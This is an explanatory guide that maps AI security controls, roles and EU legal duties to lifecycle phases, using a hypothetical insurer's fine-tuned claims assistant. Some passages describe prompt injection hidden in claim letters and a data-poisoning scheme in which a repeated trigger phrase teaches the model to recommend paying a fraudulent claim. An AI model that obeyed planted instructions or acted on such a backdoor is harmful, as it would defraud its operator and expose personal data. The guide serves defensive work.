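# Mapping AI security controls to lifecycle phases, from data preparation to model retirement

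## Controls, lifecycle phases and who is responsible

AI security means protecting AI models, and the data, software and computers behind them, against theft, tampering and misuse. Most of its methods come from ordinary computer security. One difference is that a model gets its behaviour from data, so an attacker who can change the data can change the behaviour without changing any code. Another is that each phase of a model's life, from data collection through training, testing, deployment and updates to retirement, exposes something different to attackers. Anyone securing a model needs to know which controls belong to each phase, who is responsible for them and what evidence to keep.

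In a hypothetical example, an insurance company takes an open-weight language model (one whose publisher lets anyone download it), trains it further on 200,000 old claim letters and offers it to 3,000 staff, who use it to handle new letters. They send it 30,000 requests a day, 30 of which contain hostile instructions.

### Controls and evidence

A control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers a stated security risk and that someone can check. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists eight definitions of *security control*, most of them about safeguards that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. This means that outsiders cannot read the information, nobody has altered it, and the system works when people need it. NIST's entry for *security control and privacy control* also gives a wider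 definition: any means of managing risk, including policies, procedures and organisational structures. A locked file and a rule that two people must approve each new model are therefore both controls. Telling staff to "be careful with AI" is not a control, because no record could show whether it worked.

The international standard ISO/IEC 27002 has three types of control: preventive, detective and corrective. The consultancy IsecT (2025) describes them as most effective before, during and after an incident, respectively. For the insurer's model weights, the numbers learned in training, a preventive control could be a permission setting that lets only two engineers overwrite the weights file. A detective control could be a check at every start-up, when the server computes a short fingerprint of the file and raises an alarm if it differs from the one on record. Restoring a clean copy from backup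 is corrective. If the server also refuses to start when the fingerprints differ, the check is preventive as well, so the label depends a good deal on the set-up.

Evidence is a record, such as a log, a test result or a signature, that shows a control worked over a stated period. For the fingerprint check, it might be the start-up log from July to September, with the result of every comparison. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts evidence into five categories: governance records such as policies and approvals, technical artefacts such as configurations, operational logs, assessments such as penetration tests, and statements from outside auditors. A policy shows only that somebody made a decision, so an auditor needs the log or the test to find out whether the control ran. Auditors who follow the Cloud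 Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) start with a full list of the models that a firm built or changed in the period. They compare the list with the training logs to make sure no model is missing, then look for the test records of a sample of the models.

### The six phases

A lifecycle phase is a period in a model's life with its own activities, assets and threats. *Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* (Burke, Capotondi and colleagues, 2024), written for the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, sets out six phases: preparation, development, evaluation, deployment, delivery and retirement. It lists assets without matching them to phases, so the pairings below are inferences from the activities it describes.

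During data preparation, people gather, clean and label the data, remove personal details, store the result, and arrange computers and staff. Both the data and the data cards, which record each data set's origin, owner and sensitivity, are at risk. Burke and colleagues insist on a chain of custody, a continuous record showing that nobody tampered with the data between collection and storage. In this phase, the insurer moves 200,000 letters full of medical and bank details from the claims archive into one folder.

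Development turns the data into a model. A team starting from scratch chooses an architecture, sets the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights) and trains the model. The insurer instead starts from someone else's model and only fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. This saves a great deal of money but makes the insurer rely on outsiders' work, so an attacker might now alter the downloaded weights or a software library, as well as the insurer's own code, data and new weights.

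Evaluation results determine whether the model may be released. Testers measure accuracy, look for bias between groups of people, and do red teaming, in which a team attacks the model to find its weak points. The test data need protection because a model trained on the test questions will get a high but meaningless score. The red team's report also needs protection because it may list working attacks.

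During deployment, engineers build the tested model into a working system and open it to users. They package the model with the software it needs, connect it to other programs and document stores, set up log-ins, and install filters on its inputs and outputs. The new assets are the application's code, the keys that let the model reach other systems, and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that accompany each user's text.

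Delivery covers running the live service, including monitoring, incident response, patches and updates. Prompts (the text that people send), answers and logs accumulate, and at the insurer they contain the same kinds of personal details that were removed from the training letters. The 30 hostile requests a day arrive in this phase. They are attempts at prompt injection, which means putting instructions in text that a model reads to make it act against its operator's wishes. A claimant hides the instructions in a letter, and a clerk pastes it into the service without noticing them.

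When a model is retired, staff archive what they need for later audits, delete what they are not allowed to keep, and dispose of the model. Old weights, backups and logs are easy to forget because nobody uses them. Burke and colleagues recommend archiving the training data and also deleting personal data in line with privacy law, but these recommendations conflict for a firm whose training data are claim letters.

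An organisation can set gates between phases. A gate is a decision point that a model may not pass until it meets stated conditions. The obvious place for one is between evaluation and deployment, where the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines have auditors look for documented approval by people in the right roles and for signed, version-controlled model files. The insurer could also put a gate at the end of preparation, so that training can't start until the claims department has signed off the letters.

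Real projects also return to earlier phases. Suppose the insurer starts to sell flood cover and receives letters about flooded cellars that resemble nothing in the training set. This is drift, a change over time in the inputs a model receives or in how well its outputs fit them. Burke and colleagues advise firms to set criteria for when drift calls for retraining. Retraining returns a live model to preparation, because the new letters need the same cleaning, checking and storing as the first 200,000. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies, calls for verification each time new data or user feedback enters a model. Under ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. Such an update is a trigger, an event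 that requires someone to run a control again. The old version stays in service in the meantime, so the insurer may have one model in delivery while its successor is in preparation.

### Where deployment ends and delivery begins

Burke and colleagues use "deployment" for the work of integrating the model into operational systems and "delivery" for the ongoing management after the service opens to its users. Both terms have other common meanings. In everyday usage a "deployed" model is any model in use, and in software engineering "continuous delivery" is the automated work that gets a new version ready for release, before deployment. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the research organisation RAND, draws a similar line but calls the two stages "deploy" and "operate", which are probably clearer names. The stages in the NSA guidance are "deploy and use" and "operate and monitor", which makes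 it hard to tell which one covers routine daily use.

The distinction between deployment and delivery matters for controls such as an input filter. Engineers choose the filter, set its thresholds and install it before launch, all of which is deployment. After launch, somebody has to read its alerts and adjust it as attackers change their wording, which is delivery. If the insurer files the filter under deployment alone, it will mark the control as done in the first week, and there may be nobody reading the alerts by the seventh month. Burke and colleagues do not apply the phases consistently. They put filters under deployment but list monitoring of the live model under both delivery and evaluation.

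### Nine categories of threat

Burke and colleagues sort the threats to a language-model service into nine categories. In plain words:

- Model manipulation: someone gives the model input that makes it produce wrong or misleading results. Prompt injection belongs here.
- Data poisoning: someone plants data in the training set in order to change how the model behaves.
- Sensitive data disclosure: the service leaks personal or confidential information.
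- Model theft: someone copies the model, or rebuilds it by studying how it works.
- Model failure: software bugs, broken hardware, invented facts or mistakes in operation.
- Insecure supply chain: a weakness comes in with a component or service that another party made.
- Insecure apps and plug-ins: an add-on connected to the model opens a way in for an attacker.
- Denial of service: an attacker floods the service with requests until legitimate users cannot reach it.
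- Loss of governance or compliance: the organisation breaks a law, a standard or its own policy.

The categories overlap, and not all of them are attacks. A downloaded model with poisoned training data falls under two categories, and model failure can happen without an attacker. Burke and colleagues also count honest errors and biases in the data as poisoning, whereas ETSI uses the term only for malicious data. The narrower definition is more useful for choosing controls, because nobody is trying to hide an honest error. In Burke and colleagues' list of threats, "prompt injection" is an attack, but in their account of deployment it is a harmless technique for steering the model. Security writers nearly always use the term for the attack.

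### One threat in several phases

Data poisoning shows why controls need to cover different phases, because an attack that enters during preparation may do no damage until delivery. Suppose a fraudster learns that the insurer trains its model on old claims. Over a year, the fraudster sends in a number of small, ordinary claims that all contain the same odd phrase, and the insurer pays them. During preparation, these letters go into the training folder with the rest, and no single letter looks wrong. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to link the phrase with payment, an effect that researchers have produced in experiments. A tester could find this link during evaluation, but only with a test letter that happens to contain the phrase. In delivery, the fraudster submits a large false claim containing the phrase, and the model advises the clerk to pay it.

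According to ETSI, when training data come from public sources, poisoned data is likely to be discovered only after training, if at all. The NSA guidance lists maliciously modified data as a risk in five of its six lifecycle stages, from data collection through live operation. The insurer therefore needs several controls against this threat. It can restrict and check what enters the folder during preparation, probe the model for odd behaviour during evaluation, and search its logs during delivery for payments that make no sense.

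Recovery from a poisoning attack depends on work done much earlier. The insurer can restore an older model within hours, but to retrain safely it must find and remove the planted letters. For that it needs provenance, the record of where data came from and what people did to it. If nobody kept that record during data preparation, nobody can reconstruct it reliably a year later. ETSI recommends recording the source and date of public training data so that developers can tell whether a reported poisoning attack affected their own data.

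In RAND's table of 15 control families, 11 appear in all four lifecycle phases, but each family is broad, and the controls in it can differ by phase. Access control in preparation means deciding who may open a folder of letters. In development it covers the training machines, and in delivery it covers 3,000 staff accounts and a running server. The people in charge and the logs also differ by phase. Recording access control once for the model's whole life is simpler, but it gives a firm no way to notice that one of these controls is missing.

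### Who is responsible

Several organisations usually stand behind one AI service. ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, describes AI supply chains as resting on computing capacity, on models and software libraries, and on data, each with its own players. ETSI's main roles follow roughly the same division:

- The developer creates or adapts the model. Some control catalogues, the published lists from which organisations select controls, say "model provider" instead, as in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*.
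- The operator runs the model in a service. EU law mostly says "deployer".
- The data custodian controls who may use the data, and for what, and looks after their integrity.

Unlike ETSI, CoSAI has a separate role for the cloud provider, which rents out the computers. CoSAI makes the provider responsible for securing the infrastructure and telling customers about incidents on it.

ETSI states that a single firm can hold several roles. The insurer is a developer because fine-tuning adapts a model, an operator because it runs the service, and a data custodian because it controls the letters. These roles still have distinct duties. ETSI requires developers to include an in-house data custodian when they discuss what data a system needs, and recommends that they verify that the custodian's security controls have been implemented in the system. At the insurer, the claims department, which knows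 what is in the letters, would join these discussions with the data scientists who want to use them.

The cloud provider's share of responsibility depends on the type of service the customer buys, as Microsoft tells its customers. A customer who buys a finished AI application leaves nearly all the technical work to the provider. If the insurer instead runs its open model on rented machines, under CoSAI's division the provider is responsible for computing hardware, storage and networks, and the insurer for the operating system, the serving software, the filters, the monitoring and the choice of model.

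CoSAI says each component should have exactly one accountable party. In its example, a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's defences and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the base model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for keeping customers' systems separate, which limits how far the damage spreads. The application developer should have built input checks and access limits to keep the chatbot away from such data. The organisation using the chatbot should have classified the data, decided what the chatbot could reach and kept an incident plan. Without this division, CoSAI expects each party to blame another.

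The rule is good but hard to follow. CoSAI itself departs from it for highly autonomous AI agents, where the agent's supplier and the application developer have "shared accountability". At the insurer, application developer and user organisation are the same company, so the rule is only useful there if it assigns responsibility to departments or named people. Applying it to the publisher of the open model is harder, since the insurer may have nothing from the publisher beyond a licence and a download page. ETSI concedes that some of its provisions for developers fit open-source models less well, but it also places duties on those who use the models. An operator that picks a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, and anyone who intends to use a released model must run the evaluations again.

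The insurer at least has a contract with the cloud provider, and ETSI recommends that this contract support compliance with the security requirements. If the insurer wants a record of everyone who opened the folder of claim letters, it should settle that before the letters arrive on the rented machines, and so before data preparation starts.

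## Choosing a control catalogue and a set of phases

A firm securing a model can use a published catalogue of controls instead of writing its own. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), ETSI and NIST all publish AI catalogues that sort controls by lifecycle phase, though NIST's is still a draft. They differ in length, in how strict their wording is and in how they divide a model's life into phases. A firm can take its controls from one catalogue and its phases from another, as long as it can match the phases of the two.

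### The AI Controls Matrix

The CSA's AI Controls Matrix is the longest of the three. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 control objectives in 18 domains in the June 2026 version. A control objective is a sentence or two about what an organisation has to achieve. One requires an independent audit at least once a year, and another requires checks that filter, change or block hostile input. Much of the matrix is ordinary computer security, because it contains all of the CSA's older catalogue for cloud services. Only 13 objectives belong to the domain on model security, which covers matters such as protecting the weights. Other domains also contain some AI controls, including one on prompt injection.

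The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) is a free spreadsheet that records five things about each control: its type, who owns it, which layer of the system's architecture it concerns, which phases of a language model's life it is relevant to, and which threats it addresses. The phases run from preparation to retirement, like those of Burke and colleagues. A firm can filter the spreadsheet by phase to get a first list of controls for, say, retirement. The firm still has to work out what each control involves in that phase, because the relevance entry doesn't specify the task or how often to do it.

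Control ownership is assigned across five roles: model provider, orchestrated service provider (a firm whose platform connects models to other systems), application provider, AI customer and cloud service provider. The insurer is at least a model provider, an application provider and an AI customer. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) publishes separate guidance for each role, but the guides overlap considerably. Most of the advice in the audit section of the CSA's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is the same for all providers. For risk-based audit planning, the advice specific to model providers is mainly to concentrate on training data quality, bias, robustness and ethical compliance.

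The matrix comes with a 320-question questionnaire, which the insurer could answer to assess itself or send to the cloud provider before signing a contract. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) rates this supporting material as more important than the growth in the number of controls. That seems right, since the previous version already had 243 controls. The CSA is also preparing an annex on catastrophic AI risks, with pilot assessments due in the first half of 2027, according to Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026). This annex matters more to developers of the most capable models than to an insurer with a claims tool.

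The Cloud Security Alliance uses different sets of phases outside the spreadsheet. Its guidelines for auditors divide the lifecycle into data ingestion, training, testing, deployment, updates and decommissioning for security baselines, but into design, development, deployment and operations for secure development. A firm that adopts the matrix should therefore write down one set of phases and use it throughout, or its auditors and engineers may file the same control under different phases.

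### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, is much shorter. It has 13 principles, each with two to nine provisions, which are individual requirements and recommendations. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. It covers generative AI but is not meant for academics who build systems only for research.

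In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A firm that claims to follow the standard has to meet every requirement that applies to it, but it can depart from a recommendation. The table counts both kinds of provision. A provision that contains both verbs counts as a requirement.

| Phase in the standard | Principles | Provisions with a "shall" | Provisions with only a "should" |
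|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 49 | 23 |

Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions. Maintenance, which covers the live service, is the only phase where recommendations outnumber requirements. The standard requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends analysing the logs. It also recommends, but does not require, retesting after a major update and watching for gradual changes in behaviour. A firm could therefore meet the standard without anyone reading its logs. The insurer would be wise to treat these recommendations as requirements.

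The phase headings are also a poor guide to when the work happens. ETSI requires operators to tell users about a model update before it takes place. Operators do this while the service is live, but the provision is listed under the development heading. The duty to create, test and maintain a plan for handling incidents is listed there too. Sorting ETSI's provisions by heading alone will therefore understate the work in the later phases.

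The ETSI standard is more helpful on ownership. It names the roles mainly responsible for 12 of its 13 principles, and for the remaining one, on communication with users, the individual provisions name them. It does not set intervals in months or years, whereas several of the CSA's objectives require a review at least annually. Two companion documents give examples of how to carry out the provisions and explain how to assess whether a system conforms to them.

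### NIST's draft overlay

NIST is using overlays to adapt its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, instead of writing a new catalogue. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay for a particular kind of system can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, the control on vulnerability scanning lets each organisation decide how often to scan. The draft overlay proposes scanning at deployment, after any significant change to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

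NIST's draft *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (January 2026) is an annotated outline for discussion. It covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. Each control has one or more of four tags: model training, model deployment, model maintenance and continuous. NIST has worked out 11 controls as examples and lists nearly 50 more for possible inclusion. Some of the controls the insurer most needs, such as input validation, output filtering and provenance, are listed but not yet worked out.

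Five of the 11 examples have the "continuous" tag:

- least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs
- analysing the impact of changes
- vulnerability scanning
- detecting unauthorised commands
- automated system monitoring

Each of the other six has two or three phases. This supports the view that a control seldom belongs to a single phase. However, NIST chose the examples to illustrate the format, so they may not be typical.

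The draft does not yet define "continuous". The most sensible reading is that the tag covers any control that runs all the time or that someone repeats at set intervals and after set events. It can't mean only "without a break", because vulnerability scanning has the tag and happens at intervals. It also can't simply mean "in every phase", because the control on reusing information about threats has all three phase tags but not this one.

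NIST's tags don't include retirement, so if the insurer relied on them, it would have nowhere to file the deletion of 200,000 claim letters. The overlay is also incomplete by design. NIST assumes that the organisation already has a security programme and has implemented the SP 800-53 controls for moderate-impact systems, so the overlay alone would not be enough for a firm without them. Five of the 11 examples belong to that existing set, and for them the overlay mainly adds guidance about AI. The other six are additional controls.

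On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Older documents keep the previous title, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), so anyone searching for them needs both names. NIST had planned to publish the first two volumes as drafts for public comment by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June), but in October the project's page still offered the January outline as its latest overlay text. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The volume on generative AI, which the insurer needs, comes after the first two.

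### Standards and guides with a narrower purpose

Three international standards often appear beside these catalogues, each with a different purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews with which an organisation governs its AI, and organisations can be certified against it. Its controls are broad. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists their headings in *ISO 42001*, including "AI system verification and validation" and "AI system operation and monitoring". A firm can use the standard to show that it has a process for testing models, but it will need another source for the tests themselves.

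ISO/IEC 5338, *AI system life cycle processes*, adapts established processes for engineering systems and software, and adds some that are particular to AI, such as data engineering and continuous validation. Burke and colleagues drew on it for their six phases. ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, defines terms and describes life cycle stages. ETSI maps its own phases to these stages, which makes them a useful common reference. Neither standard is a control catalogue.

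Some free guides deal more directly with daily work. The software security foundation OWASP is writing a verification standard for AI. The central goal of its chapter *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* is that only authorised and validated models reach production, and the chapter covers changes from development to decommissioning. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a guide to securing machine-learning pipelines with open-source tools, including tools for signing files. This guide helps engineers who know which control they want and need software to implement it.

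RAND adds an order of priority. Its researchers weighted published lists of threats, calculated which controls might reduce risk the most and put those first. Its table for training and fine-tuning starts with anonymisation and data minimisation, which suits a firm whose training data are claim letters. RAND says the order is only a starting point because threats and existing controls differ between organisations. It still helps a small team that has time for only ten of 50 tasks.

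### How the phases line up

The table maps four sets of phases to the six that Burke and colleagues use. Part of the mapping to the ISO/IEC stages comes from ETSI. The other matches are inferred from the work that each scheme assigns to each phase.

| Phase | ETSI | NIST | RAND | ISO/IEC 22989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Secure design and secure development | Model training | Design | Inception; design and development |
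| Development | Secure development | Model training | Develop | Design and development |
| Evaluation | Secure development | No phase of its own; split between training and deployment | Develop | Verification and validation |
| Deployment | Secure deployment | Model deployment | Deploy | Deployment |
| Delivery | Secure maintenance | Model maintenance, and probably part of model deployment | Operate | Operation and monitoring; continuous validation |
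| Retirement | Secure end of life | None | No phase of its own; controls in design and operate | Retirement |

The schemes differ most over evaluation. Only ISO/IEC 22989 gives it a separate stage, as Burke and colleagues do. ETSI and RAND treat testing as part of development, so the team that builds the model can easily end up deciding whether it is ready. A separate phase makes it easier to have someone else approve the release.

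The two sources also start the lifecycle at different points. ETSI's requirements start with the decision whether to build a system, when the firm has to document the problem it wants to solve and the security risks. Burke and colleagues start with data, although they advise defining the model's purpose during preparation. The insurer can file ETSI's early requirements, including staff training and threat modelling, under preparation. Otherwise it might collect the letters before deciding whether it needs them.

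"Continuous" is awkward as a phase because it describes how often work is done, not when in the model's life it happens. ISO/IEC 22989 has continuous validation as a stage, but in practice this work happens while the model is operating. Recording the phase and the frequency separately is simpler. A vulnerability scan would then have entries for development, deployment and delivery, each with its own interval.

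A filter against prompt injection shows why the translation matters. The CSA's matrix puts it under input validation, in the domain for application and interface security. The closest provisions in ETSI's standard are under design, which requires systems to withstand hostile input, and under development, which requires developers and operators to check and sanitise inputs. RAND lists input validation in all four of its phases, while NIST lists it among the controls still to be worked out. These bodies are mostly describing different parts of the same job, though their headings could give the impression that they disagree about when to filter.

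The six phases are the most practical choice for the insurer, despite the confusing names "deployment" and "delivery". They separate evaluation from development, include retirement, and cover the same span as the CSA's phase column. A firm that already uses ETSI's five phases has less reason to change, but it should at least split testing from development.

### What the CSA's comparison figures mean

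The CSA has published comparisons of its matrix with five other frameworks, including AIC4, a catalogue for AI cloud services from Germany's federal cyber security office, and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Bregkou reports how many of the 247 objectives have no gap, a partial gap or a full gap against each framework.

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | CSA's rating of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
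| AIC4 | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST's AI risk framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

A full gap is an objective in the CSA's matrix that the other framework does not cover. The 85 full gaps for the EU AI Act are therefore not legal duties that the matrix lacks. Many of them concern data centres, encryption and similar matters, which the Act does not prescribe in detail. The figures also do not show how much of the Act a firm would satisfy by following the matrix. If a law contained a single duty and one objective in the matrix met it, this method could produce 246 full gaps even though the matrix covered the whole law. To check its compliance, a firm has to start from the law and look for a control that meets each duty.

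The numbers are more useful for estimating extra work. A firm that already meets ISO/IEC 42001 has 145 of the matrix's objectives covered, 97 partly covered and only five entirely new. These figures probably understate the work, because ISO/IEC 42001 is written in broad terms and the firm may have a policy on a subject but still have to build the control.

The ratings are less reliable than the counts. AIUC-1 has more full gaps than the EU AI Act, but the CSA rates its alignment as high and the Act's as moderate. Bregkou's reason is that 97 of the 104 full gaps are general security controls, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards. That is fair, but Bregkou also says that NIST and the EU left out infrastructure security on purpose, and the CSA gives them no similar credit. The CSA also has an interest in the comparison because it runs STAR for AI, an assurance programme based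 on the matrix, in which firms can publish a self-assessment or obtain a certificate from an outside auditor. None of this makes the counts wrong.

### Which catalogue suits which organisation

A small firm, or one securing its first model, should probably start with ETSI's standard. One person can read it in an afternoon, and its 49 requirements make a reasonable minimum. It suits firms in Europe especially well because national bodies there have to adopt it. It is weakest on the live service, so the firm should add its own rules for reading logs and retesting updates. RAND's priorities can help the firm decide what to do first.

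The CSA's matrix is a better fit for a firm that sells AI services or runs them in the cloud, particularly if its customers ask for proof. It has the most detailed material for auditors, and a firm that already follows the CSA's cloud catalogue can extend that work. But the matrix is large. Even at only two hours per control, assessing all 247 would take one person 494 hours, or about 12 working weeks. A firm should therefore select controls by role and phase before it starts assessing them.

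US federal agencies and their contractors mostly use SP 800-53 already, so NIST's overlays will suit them once they are finished. Until then, agencies and contractors can apply the general catalogue, use the January outline as a guide to NIST's thinking, and add their own controls for retirement. An organisation that mainly needs a certificate showing that it governs AI properly can choose ISO/IEC 42001 and take the technical controls from ETSI or the CSA.

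The insurer would do well to combine the ETSI and CSA documents. It can adopt ETSI's requirements as its minimum, make the recommendations on logs and retesting mandatory, and group all the controls under the six phases. Where a provision is too general to check, the CSA's guidelines for auditors can supply the detail. For example, ETSI requires developers to have processes to authenticate their assets and control versions, and the CSA's check for signed, version-controlled model files is specific enough for an engineer to turn into a test.

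## Legal duties at each phase

Following a catalogue is voluntary, but the law imposes some security duties. In Europe, most AI-specific duties come from the AI Act. It bans a few uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" systems closely, sets separate rules for general-purpose models and requires little of everything else. The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products that contain software, and California's SB 53 covers the developers of the largest models.

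The AI Act places most duties on the provider, which is the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. It places fewer on the deployer, which is the firm that operates the system. A firm that builds a system for its own staff is both, so the insurer would still have a provider's duties if it kept its assistant in-house.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

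The timetable changed in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the core rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

- 2 February 2025: bans on certain uses, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI
- 2 August 2025: duties on providers of general-purpose models
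- 2 August 2026: most other rules, including transparency duties and fines for providers of general-purpose models
- 2 December 2026: new bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent
- 2 December 2027: rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as pricing life and health insurance
- 2 August 2028: rules for high-risk AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices

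The law firm Steptoe points out that the Omnibus did not defer duties that already applied, including those on general-purpose models.

The delay covers only three sections of the Act, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and operators. Conformity assessment (Article 43), post-market monitoring (Article 72) and incident reporting (Article 73) are in other sections, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they have little to apply to, because the rules that make a system high-risk are not yet in effect. The sensible reading is that all three have no practical effect for Annex III systems until December 2027, though this is not explicit in the text.

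Systems already in use when the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the insurer launched a high-risk assistant in November 2027, it could run the assistant unchanged without meeting those rules, but a January 2028 launch would have to comply from the first day. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Omnibus mainly delayed the rules and changed little of substance. Security teams can therefore still use the work they did for the original deadline.

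### High-risk systems from preparation to retirement

Article 9 of the amended Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. This work starts during data preparation with foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and continues with data from the live service. Article 10 also applies from data preparation. The provider must document where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, and how staff cleaned and labelled the data. It must also look for bias and gaps.

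Article 11 requires technical documentation before release. Annex IV lists its contents, including test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and the cybersecurity measures. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, under Article 18, retain it for ten years after the system enters service. The provider should therefore start the file during development, when the tests are run and the reports can be signed.

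For evaluation, Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds chosen before testing rather than after seeing the results. This is the closest the Act comes to a technical gate. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. Providers of the other systems do their own assessments, so a firm that wants an independent decision has to arrange one.

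The operator's duties start at deployment. Under Article 26, it must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. Better evidence is a named reviewer, a list of the events that require them to step in, and a record of what they did.

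Several duties apply at once during delivery. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, and Article 26 requires the operator to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. At the insurer, six months of logs would cover about 5.5 million requests. That minimum is short for slow attacks such as data poisoning.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. ETSI only recommends analysing logs, so a provider that met ETSI's requirements but ignored its recommendations could still break the law. The Commission's guidance on these plans, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

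Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider has at most 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the breach is widespread or the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Of the insurer's 30 hostile requests a day, those that the filter stops would not need to be reported, because they cause no such harm.

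After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, but must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance on incidents also covers this restriction. Engineers usually want to patch a fault at once, so the incident plan should require them to save the weights, settings and logs first.

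The Act contains little about model retirement. Its ten-year retention rule applies to documentation and may conflict with duties to erase personal data. None of these articles specifies how to dispose of a model.

### Outcomes and named controls

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the main security provision for high-risk systems. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs that cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. But the Act does not require any particular filter, test or signature, or set a limit on how many attacks may succeed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in Article 15 and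 in the equivalent rule for general-purpose models.

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it complies with the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's timetable briefing, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had published only one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. Until those are published, a provider has to choose and justify its own controls, and the ETSI and CSA catalogues are a reasonable basis for doing so.

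The law is more specific about sensitive data. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets firms use special categories of personal data, such as health data, to find and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data would not work. The firm must limit reuse, apply measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes), document who has access, and keep the data from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor can check each of these duties. Article 4a also covers systems that are not high-risk, so it matters to the insurer however its system is classified.

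### When a change restarts the conformity assessment

Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same firm keeps using it. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

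Suppose the insurer's assistant is high-risk. In its first assessment, the insurer plans to retrain it every quarter on up to 20,000 new letters, and to release the result only if accuracy is at least 94% and fewer than 1% of test injections succeed. A retrained model that meets these conditions is a planned change. Switching to a different base model is outside the plan and would almost certainly require a new assessment. So would using the assistant to price policies, because that changes its purpose. The letters about flooded cellars are less clear-cut. They may fit within the 20,000, but if the test set has no flood letters, the accuracy score doesn't measure how well the model handles them.

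Article 43 grants the exemption for planned changes to systems that "continue to learn" after release, which Recital 128 describes as automatic adaptation. Quarterly retraining by engineers doesn't fit that description well. However, VDE, a German technology association, summarises the exemption without limiting it to systems that keep learning, and the Act's definition of substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider foresaw. The insurer could probably rely on the definition, but only if the plan was in its documentation from the start. The US medical device regulator has a similar system of pre-approved changes.

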